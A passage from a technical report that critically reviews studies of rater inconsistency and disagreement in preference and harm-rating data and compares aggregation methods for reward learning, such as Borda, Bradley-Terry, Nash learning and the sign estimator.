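With enough repeated and overlapping judgments, a statistical model can estimate how much variation comes from the items, how much from the raters, and how much from particular combinations of rater and item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this, in which a label depends on the meaning people share, the rater's own lasting interpretation of the item, the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies, and momentary influences such as fatigue. In this report's terms, the lasting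 interpretation is heterogeneity, the momentary influences are inconsistency, and difficulty includes ambiguity.

They test the framework on 500 entailment questions from a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators each labelled the questions and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. The main model is

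log-odds that a judge accepts a label = constant + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair.

The last term is high when a particular judge tends to accept a particular labeller's reasoning.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |

The item variance means that everyone was less willing to accept the labels for some questions, which is consistent with ambiguity. The judge variance means that some people were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit lasting individual differences better than a single shared truth.

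The figures only partly support that conclusion. Under their own criterion, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but both are smaller. Their case rests largely on the judge variance. Strictness is a lasting difference between people, but like generosity it would mostly cancel if the judges compared two labels instead of accepting or rejecting each one. The estimates are also rough because they are based on only four people.

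The model also leaves 58% of the total variance unexplained. This share is the logistic noise, which has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, in the same units. The model has no term for a judge's lasting view of a particular item, so the noise mixes such views with inconsistency.

The results also depend on how errors are defined. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label as errors, errors varied more across items than across annotators, with variances of 0.55 and 0.09. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, the annotator variance was 1.41 and the item variance was almost zero. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first definition, but lower odds under the second. Annotators often stood by their labels on items that divided the group.

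Raters can also differ persistently about which system is best. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of tests for emotionally expressive writing in several languages, three raters scored the output of eight systems on 290 items. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences in generosity would cancel in pairwise choices, but the raters also favoured different systems, too consistently across the items for chance to explain. The differences between the systems' average scores were significant when the analysis considered only these three raters, but not when it treated them as a sample from a larger population (p = 0.76). The pattern supports heterogeneity, although differences in how raters use a scale could produce some of it.

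### What ratings can reveal about choices

Ratings and pairwise choices respond differently to noise. A generous mood makes a rater's scores look inconsistent from one day to the next but cancels in a comparison. Ratings can also look stable when choices change often. Suppose a rater values two answers at 70 and 72, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two ratings of the same answer will fall within 15 points of each other 97% of the time. If the same errors affect direct comparisons, the rater will change their choice 48% of the time when the comparison is repeated.

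A rating can change little when repeated and still produce a different choice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. On the five-point preference scale in the three-day retest, a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie.

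Raters may also disagree more when they rate items separately than when they compare them directly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged images both ways. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of 612 pairs when they compared the images directly, but on 52.7% when their preferences were inferred from separate ratings. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating, a reversal psychologists have known about since the 1970s.

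Harm labels also differ from pairwise choices in that raters score the request itself rather than choose between two replies to it. Two people may agree that a request is dangerous but disagree about whether a blunt refusal is better than a sympathetic one.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many responses in preference data don't express preferences. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with their own answers at other times. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

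Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, where participants score chatbots' replies during conversations. They found 44 cases in which one participant's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion but answered anyway | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
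| Constructed preference | The rater formed a judgment on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared about the issue but had no firm view | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

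The cases show that large changes happen, but not how often, because the analysis left out the repeats that received similar scores. The 44 cases come from 136 inconsistent pairs, which make up 19.9% of the 683 pairs of near-identical prompts that the same person had rated. The replies were identical in only 65 of the 136, so many of the others may be different scores for different replies. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%, and the paper does not reconcile the two counts.

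The researchers assigned the categories by judging what people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. But a rater might have wanted a warmer greeting on one occasion, or found the same reply less apt because of the earlier conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a missing opinion and a very unstable one can produce identical ratings.

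### Wording and harm ratings

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 annotators of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, and counted the 240 (35.7%) that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

This count is too high. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected.

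The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. The average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted annotators' judgments in the same direction. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had nearly equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Individual inconsistency or personal reactions to the wording could explain those differences.

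### What removing inconsistent annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues then compared more and less consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same annotator's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The paper treats this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it may be high even for an annotator who would repeat every score exactly. For example, an annotator might consistently give four privacy prompts 10, 40, 70 and 100 because some are more harmful than others.

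Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than those with ratios above it, and the correlation between an annotator's average ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards permissiveness. But the correlation could also arise because strict annotators score almost everything in the dangerous themes near 100 and everything in the harmless ones near zero, which gives a low ratio even without repeated judgments.

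Mean ratings differ by 13.2 points between the two halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent half shifts the overall mean by about 6.6 points, not by over 13 as the paper's abstract says.

According to the abstract, filtering also changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulations behind this claim, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If there were 150 prompts, the 28 changes from both simulations together would be about 18.6%, and the 17 from removing the less consistent annotators would be about 11%.

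Even that smaller change matters for a safety label. It shows that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate. If the ratio partly measures strictness, the filter removes permissive annotators whose views may be stable.

### Whether some people are simply unreliable

Ghafouri and colleagues found no easy way to identify inconsistent annotators in advance. In PluriHarms, they tried to predict 2,216 inconsistency ratios from the age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics of 97 annotators, but all the effects were small. After accounting for these characteristics, the variance between harm themes was 0.036 and the variance between annotators was 0.008, so the ratio varied more with the theme than with the annotator.

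The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that can be predicted. The evidence supports the claim that it can't be predicted, but testing whether it is stable would require measuring the same people's inconsistency at different times. Some people could be careless every time even if carelessness is unrelated to age or political party. The similar self-agreement rates in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues also suggest that inconsistency is common among ordinary annotators.

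### Can a random utility model handle missing opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random utility model suits weak preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the model can represent this as a modest preference for A, and training on it may be reasonable. But they object that the model can't distinguish such a preference from cases where the rater has no opinion or where something irrelevant, such as wording or order, systematically influences the choice.

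The objection is correct about missing opinions when the data contain only forced choices, because developers can detect missing opinions only if raters can decline to choose.

Developers can, however, vary systematic influences such as answer order and estimate their effects. Suppose a rater chooses A 90% of the time when it appears first and 60% of the time when it appears second. The average is 75%, and a standard Bradley-Terry fit gives A a utility gap of 1.1. A random utility model with a term for order would instead estimate a gap of 1.3, plus a bonus of 0.9 for whichever answer comes first. The same approach works for wording if raters see several versions of a request.

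Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer models can fit such patterns, but argue that developers should treat the categories differently, by discarding answers from people without opinions, improving questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repairing faulty tasks. That is a good reason to identify the cause of the noise. But it is a criticism of the data more than of random utility models, since most preference datasets lack the repeats and variations needed to identify the cause.

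Even with repeated and reworded questions, raters who interpret the task differently can appear to have different values. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether questions work differently for different groups.

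### How consistent are AI judges?

It is easy to ask a language model the same question repeatedly, but the evidence from doing so is also limited. In Shvets's study, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each annotated every myth ten times in fresh sessions. Their labels were more consistent than the expert's, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison favours the models, because their runs were almost simultaneous while the expert's were weeks or months apart.

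For pairwise choices, researchers more often swap the order of the answers than repeat the question unchanged. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), an AI judge compared research proposals by four language models. It judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and gave the same verdict both times on 950 (79%). The other 21% may reflect order bias as well as random inconsistency, and separating them would also require repeats in the same order.

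A second judge, from a different family of models, agreed with the first on 79.9% of the 950 stable pairs. Some of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences between the two judges, because the first had given the same verdict twice on each of these pairs. The second judge's inconsistency could account for the rest.

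## How should judgments be combined under each reading?

Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 between answers A and B because they judge a fact imperfectly. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time and both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the vote makes A about 3,300 times as likely as B to be the better answer. A developer should then give everyone A, including the 40 who chose B, because they were mistaken. If the raters instead want different things, giving everyone A makes those 40 worse off, and the right choice depends on how much. For example, if each of A's supporters gains 1 unit of utility from A and each of B's supporters loses 3, giving everyone A causes a net loss of 60 units.

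### One set of votes, two winners

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet treated voting as a way to estimate a fact. In his model, each judgment about a pair is independently correct with the same probability p, above one half. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) describes his proposal to choose the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. A ranking that contradicts k of n judgments gives the votes a probability of p^(n−k)(1 − p)^k, which is highest when k is smallest. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1988 that Condorcet's proposal leads to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments.

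Using the same p for every pair ignores the strength of preferences. Random utility models account for it by letting the chance of a correct judgment grow with the utility gap. This can change the winner, as in an example from *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020).

| Comparison | Votes for the first answer | Votes for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
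| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 10 | 1 |

Kemeny's rule ranks A first, because A wins both its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, with a score of 0.32 against 0 for A and −1.26 for C. B beats C by a wide margin, while A beats C only narrowly, and this indirect evidence for B outweighs A's one-vote lead over B.

If the votes are noisy measurements of a single quality, the indirect inference is reasonable, because every comparison helps to locate every answer on the same scale. If raters have different tastes, B's large win over C is little evidence that people prefer B to A, and the direct vote is a better guide. The same 21 votes can therefore favour B under one reading and A under the other. More votes would help to choose between the readings. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although A won the direct vote, and with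 so few votes sampling error can explain the mismatch. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the model would clearly not fit.

### What a fitted model guarantees to the raters

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that pooling many people's comparisons partly undermines the reason for using the noise model, which describes one person with an imprecise sense of utility. They therefore ask whether the fitted ranking behaves sensibly as a voting rule, even if the model is wrong.

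It passes two of the four tests. One is Pareto efficiency, which means that if every rater has a higher utility for A than for B, the pooled ranking also puts A above B. This holds provided that the developers collect enough comparisons of every pair, because if the ranking put B above A, swapping their scores would fit the votes better. The other is monotonicity, which means that an extra vote for A over B can never lower A's score relative to any other answer, or raise B's. The proof requires the logarithm of the link function to be concave, so it covers the probit and logistic links but not the Cauchy and Student-t.

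The fitted ranking fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. The 21 votes above are a counterexample. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random win rates for three answers whose pairwise majorities formed a consistent ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit departed from that ranking in 16.6% of cases, and the Thurstone fit in 17.8%.

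It also fails separability, which requires that if two datasets each rank A above C, the combined data do too. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In one, C also beats B by 100 to 1, and in the other, B beats A by 100 to 1. Each dataset ranks A above C, but together they rank C first and A last. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible, since the two 100-to-1 results together are strong evidence for C over A. But the results can be combined this way only if both datasets measure the same utilities. If they come from two countries with different tastes, the combined ranking contradicts both countries on A and C.

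These guarantees also assume that each answer can receive any score. The earlier exception, in which a reward that is linear in fixed features reverses a unanimous preference, comes from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). The paper explains that the same parameters have to fit every comparison, so training may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit comparisons that affect the loss more. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the axioms as constraints in a linear programme and proves that every solution satisfies Pareto efficiency and three majority conditions.

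Another problem is that near-copies of an answer can change the ranking. In the earlier example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, B had a Borda count of 0.60 and A had 0.57. Adding two paraphrases of A to the comparisons puts A ahead, by 0.54 to 0.52, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight in the loss to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers must still decide how to measure similarity.

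### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training procedure, works well in practice despite failing many axioms. They attribute this to developers usually collecting only one label per pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it won. If one answer beat all the others, it has the most wins and the reward model ranks it first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

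The proof is correct for the recorded labels, but each "majority" in it consists of one person. If the population splits 60 to 40, that person has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the population's majority. An answer's expected number of wins is the sum of its win rates, which is its Borda count again. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will therefore tend towards the population's Borda ranking, even though each pair has only one label.

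Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental, because it results from limited budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose training on the majority's choice alone. This ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it would rank A first, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already train on majority votes, usually because they regard the minority's labels as noise.

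### How much average utility can be lost

If raters have different tastes and the aim is to maximise average utility, pooled votes may not contain enough information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model,

P(A over B) = σ(β(u_A − u_B)).

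All users share the same β, the inverse of the noise scale. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any language model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, given the worst possible population and unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

When each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

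(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The table gives this limit and the highest distortion that the Borda count could have according to the proof.

| β | Chance of choosing the better answer at a gap of 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof uses a population whose votes can't be used to identify the answer with the highest average utility. In this population, β = 5, and 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for every other. The remaining 97.5% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for every other. The few users who want the special answer choose it almost every time, while the rest have only a slight preference against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, even though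 the special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within that user's choices. But the same limit still applies to methods, including Borda, that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a language model to win at least half of its comparisons against any alternative model, without scoring individual answers. If one answer beats all the others by majority vote, the ideal model always gives that answer. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one, it gives each answer a third of the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces this solution to the maximal lotteries that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

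No single set of rewards can represent such a cycle. Dong and colleagues show that adding detail to a reward model can increase the number of cycles, because the model then distinguishes answers that a coarser one would treat as the same. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

The guarantee for Nash learning follows from drawing a straight line above the logistic curve. For utilities between 0 and 1, the win rate of X over Y is at most

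1/2 + β(L × average utility of X − ℓ × average utility of Y),

where L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Let X be the model from Nash learning and Y the model with the highest average utility. X wins at least half the time, so the term in brackets can't be negative. Y's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times that of X, and L/ℓ equals the limit above.

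This guarantee also holds when training has to keep the language model close to a reference version, a case in which RLHF can do much worse. Suppose β is 5, 97% of users have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for answers A, B and C, and the other 3% care only about B, with a utility of 1. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.03, and A beats B 71% of the time. But B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C 3.2% of the time. If 99% of the sampled answers are C, these rare wins over C determine the scores, and the reward model ranks B above A. This does no harm if the language model can always answer C. But if the reference model almost never gives C, training may favour B over A, even though A's average utility is more than six times as high.

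Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way. They add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled votes, so the top-ranked language model may not be the most useful on average.

The guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, so a subgroup may still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks to extend the guarantee to several overlapping groups at once, using language models that respond differently to different users.

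### Why noisier raters can be more informative

The best possible guarantee improves as β falls, and approaches 1 as β approaches zero. This is because the logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so noisier votes reflect strength of preference more faithfully. According to Gölz and colleagues, classical results show that when raters are perfectly consistent, even the best method can have distortion that grows with the square root of the number of answers, and Borda's distortion is infinite.

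This doesn't mean developers should look for careless raters. The guarantee assumes unlimited votes, and noisy votes are weak evidence. If everyone has a gap of 0.1, the win rate differs from 50% by 12 percentage points when β is 5, and about 70 votes are enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. When β is 0.1, the difference is 0.25 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 160,000 votes.

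Only some kinds of noise give strong preferences more weight relative to mild ones. Random clicks and flipped labels don't, because they shrink every group's lead by the same proportion. For the same reason, a developer gains nothing by adding random errors to recorded votes. The argument also requires all users to have the same β. If some users are noisier than others, the noisier users' preferences affect the vote less.

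### The sign estimator

Gölz and colleagues make a worst-case assumption about how tastes vary. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that a milder assumption makes it possible to rank answers by average utility. They first examine why a standard logistic fit gets the ranking wrong.

As in mixed logit, each rater has their own feature weights. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the same direction as

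average over raters of (v × rater's weights),

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, and p is the rater's probability of choosing the first answer. This quantity is 0.24 for a rater who chooses an answer 60% of the time and 0.01 for one who chooses it 99% of the time. The fit therefore discounts people with strong preferences because their choices are predictable.

The formula in Aouad and colleagues' paper implies that a rater's influence on the logistic fit levels off as the rater's weights grow, because v shrinks in proportion and the product of the two stops growing. This is milder than their conclusion that, in the limit, the fit gives the most opinionated raters no weight. For example, if two raters have the same tastes but their utility gaps have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the second has ten times as much influence on average utility but only 1.9 times as much on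 the logistic fit.

Their remedy is to change the loss. The sign estimator counts how many labels contradict the model's ranking:

loss = 1 if r_chosen < r_rejected, and 0 otherwise.

A label that favors the lower-utility item adds the same penalty whether the model's utility gap is small or large. The model is therefore fitted to agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible, with more weight on lopsided votes, rather than to match the size of each majority.

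Majority voting recovers the ranking by average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that raters' gaps are spread evenly on both sides of the average gap. For example, if half the raters have a gap of 3.5 in favour of A and half have a gap of −2.5, the average gap is 0.5 and A wins 52% of the votes. If the average gap were zero, symmetry would make the vote even, and raising everyone's gap by the same amount can only increase A's share, so the answer with the higher average utility always wins the majority. Normally distributed tastes, a common choice in mixed logit models, are symmetric.

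In the earlier 70–30 example, the utility gaps are not symmetric around their average, because the majority's gap is 1.8 above it and the minority's is 4.2 below it. The sign estimator therefore picks A, the narrow winner of the vote, although B has the higher average utility. With only one pair of answers, the sign estimator always picks the same winner as the logistic fit. It can improve on the logistic fit only when a single reward model is fitted to many pairs.

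Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", simulations of real people based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each twin would prefer the first answer. The researchers fitted a set of feature weights to each twin's probabilities and treated the average as the true target. They then generated votes and compared the two estimators.

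| | Standard logistic fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from true average utility | 12% | 8% |

The researchers did not make the twins' tastes symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption doesn't hold exactly. It also did better than a method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups, even though that method used information about which rater gave each label. But a single language model simulated all the twins, so the test doesn't show how asymmetric real people's tastes are. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one. But predicting choices is different from recovering average utility, which nobody can observe directly in such data.

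The sign estimator also has practical drawbacks. Its loss changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth approximation. The error in the estimated direction is only guaranteed to shrink with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error may take eight times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual square-root rule.

### What rater identities add

Developers can avoid the symmetry assumption if they record which rater gave each label. Shirali and colleagues study two versions of this approach, one that needs little information about raters and one that needs a lot.

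The modest version needs only two labels from each rater, which can be about different questions. A model learns how likely the same person is to make any two given choices, and this shows how widely raters' gaps vary for a particular pair. If the average gap is d and the variance of the gaps is V, the pooled win rate is approximately

σ(d) + ½σ''(d)V,

where σ'' measures the curvature of the logistic curve. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2, so the average is 1 and V is 1. The pooled win rate is 69%, from which DPO infers a gap of 0.80. The corrected formula gives 1.03. The correction is less reliable when tastes vary widely, because it is an approximation around the average.

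The demanding version divides people into equally common types and collects a label from every type for each pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then recover average utility by training only on pairs where all the types agree. If the types choose independently, the odds of unanimous agreement on A rather than B are

e^(sum of all the types' gaps),

so unanimous votes reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence the average.

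This method gets the 70–30 example right. Ten types can represent the population, seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −5. The gaps add up to −8, so when all ten agree, they choose B about 3,000 times as often as A. But they agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, because all seven of A's supporters must choose B by chance. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably recover average utility only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree.

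The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and learning from unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison doesn't account for the extra labels needed to reach unanimity, because the researchers kept asking the simulated raters about each pair until all three agreed.

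A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data. This uses every label, but it requires more training, and the types' rewards must be in the same unit.

### Choosing what to aim for

The table compares four possible targets in three examples from earlier sections: the 70–30 split, the three answers from Siththaranjan and colleagues, and the users who want long, short or medium-length summaries.

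| Target | 70–30 split | Three answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | B | A | Long or short |
| Majority | A | A | Medium |
| Borda count | A | B | Medium |
| Personalised | A for 70%, B for 30% | A for 60%, B for 30%, C for 10% | Each user's favourite |

The case for average utility is strongest when a choice affects some people much more than others, as with the low-income applicants who need information about grants. But it also requires the most information, because developers must compare the strength of different people's preferences. Some people would also give extra weight to those who are worst off. Halpern and colleagues mention Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one answer gives two groups a utility of 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the averages are equal but the products are 4 and 3, so the even split has higher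 Nash welfare. Adding 2 to all of the second group's utilities changes the products to 8 and 9, which reverses the ranking, and we can't tell from people's choices alone whether to add that constant.

Majority rule avoids comparing strengths of preference, because each person's vote counts equally. Adding or removing other answers doesn't change the vote between A and B. If raters are independent, equally reliable and more often right than wrong, majority rule is also the best way to settle a question of fact between two answers. But a large group that cares little can outvote a small one with a great deal at stake, and majorities may form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

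The Borda count always produces a ranking, and standard reward models already approximate it. It suits a developer who wants a broadly acceptable answer, but it is sensitive to the choice of alternatives. Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of 1,519 Pew survey questions, and the top option for 9%.

Personalised models suit lasting differences in taste. In the example with three answers, giving everyone A yields an average utility of 6, while giving each person their favourite yields 7.1. A single model could instead vary its answers in proportion to the votes, which Xiao and colleagues call preference matching. With a 60–40 split in favour of A, it would give A 60% of the time, so the minority would sometimes get the answer they want. But on average only 52% of users would get their preferred answer, compared with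 60% if the model always gave A and 100% with perfect personalisation.

Personalisation works badly if raters disagree because each is inconsistent. Fitting a separate model to each of 100 identical raters leaves each model with a hundredth of the labels and a standard error ten times that of a single model fitted to all the data. Personalisation would also give people wrong answers that match their own mistakes. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

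The best way to combine judgments on an ambiguous comparison depends on why it is ambiguous. When 20 raters prefer A and 80 have no view, all four targets allow A for everyone, because it leaves nobody worse off. When a request has two possible meanings, raters who choose A and raters who choose B are answering different questions, so developers should combine judgments separately for each meaning. The language model then needs to work out which meaning the user intends each time, since the same person may mean different things on different occasions.
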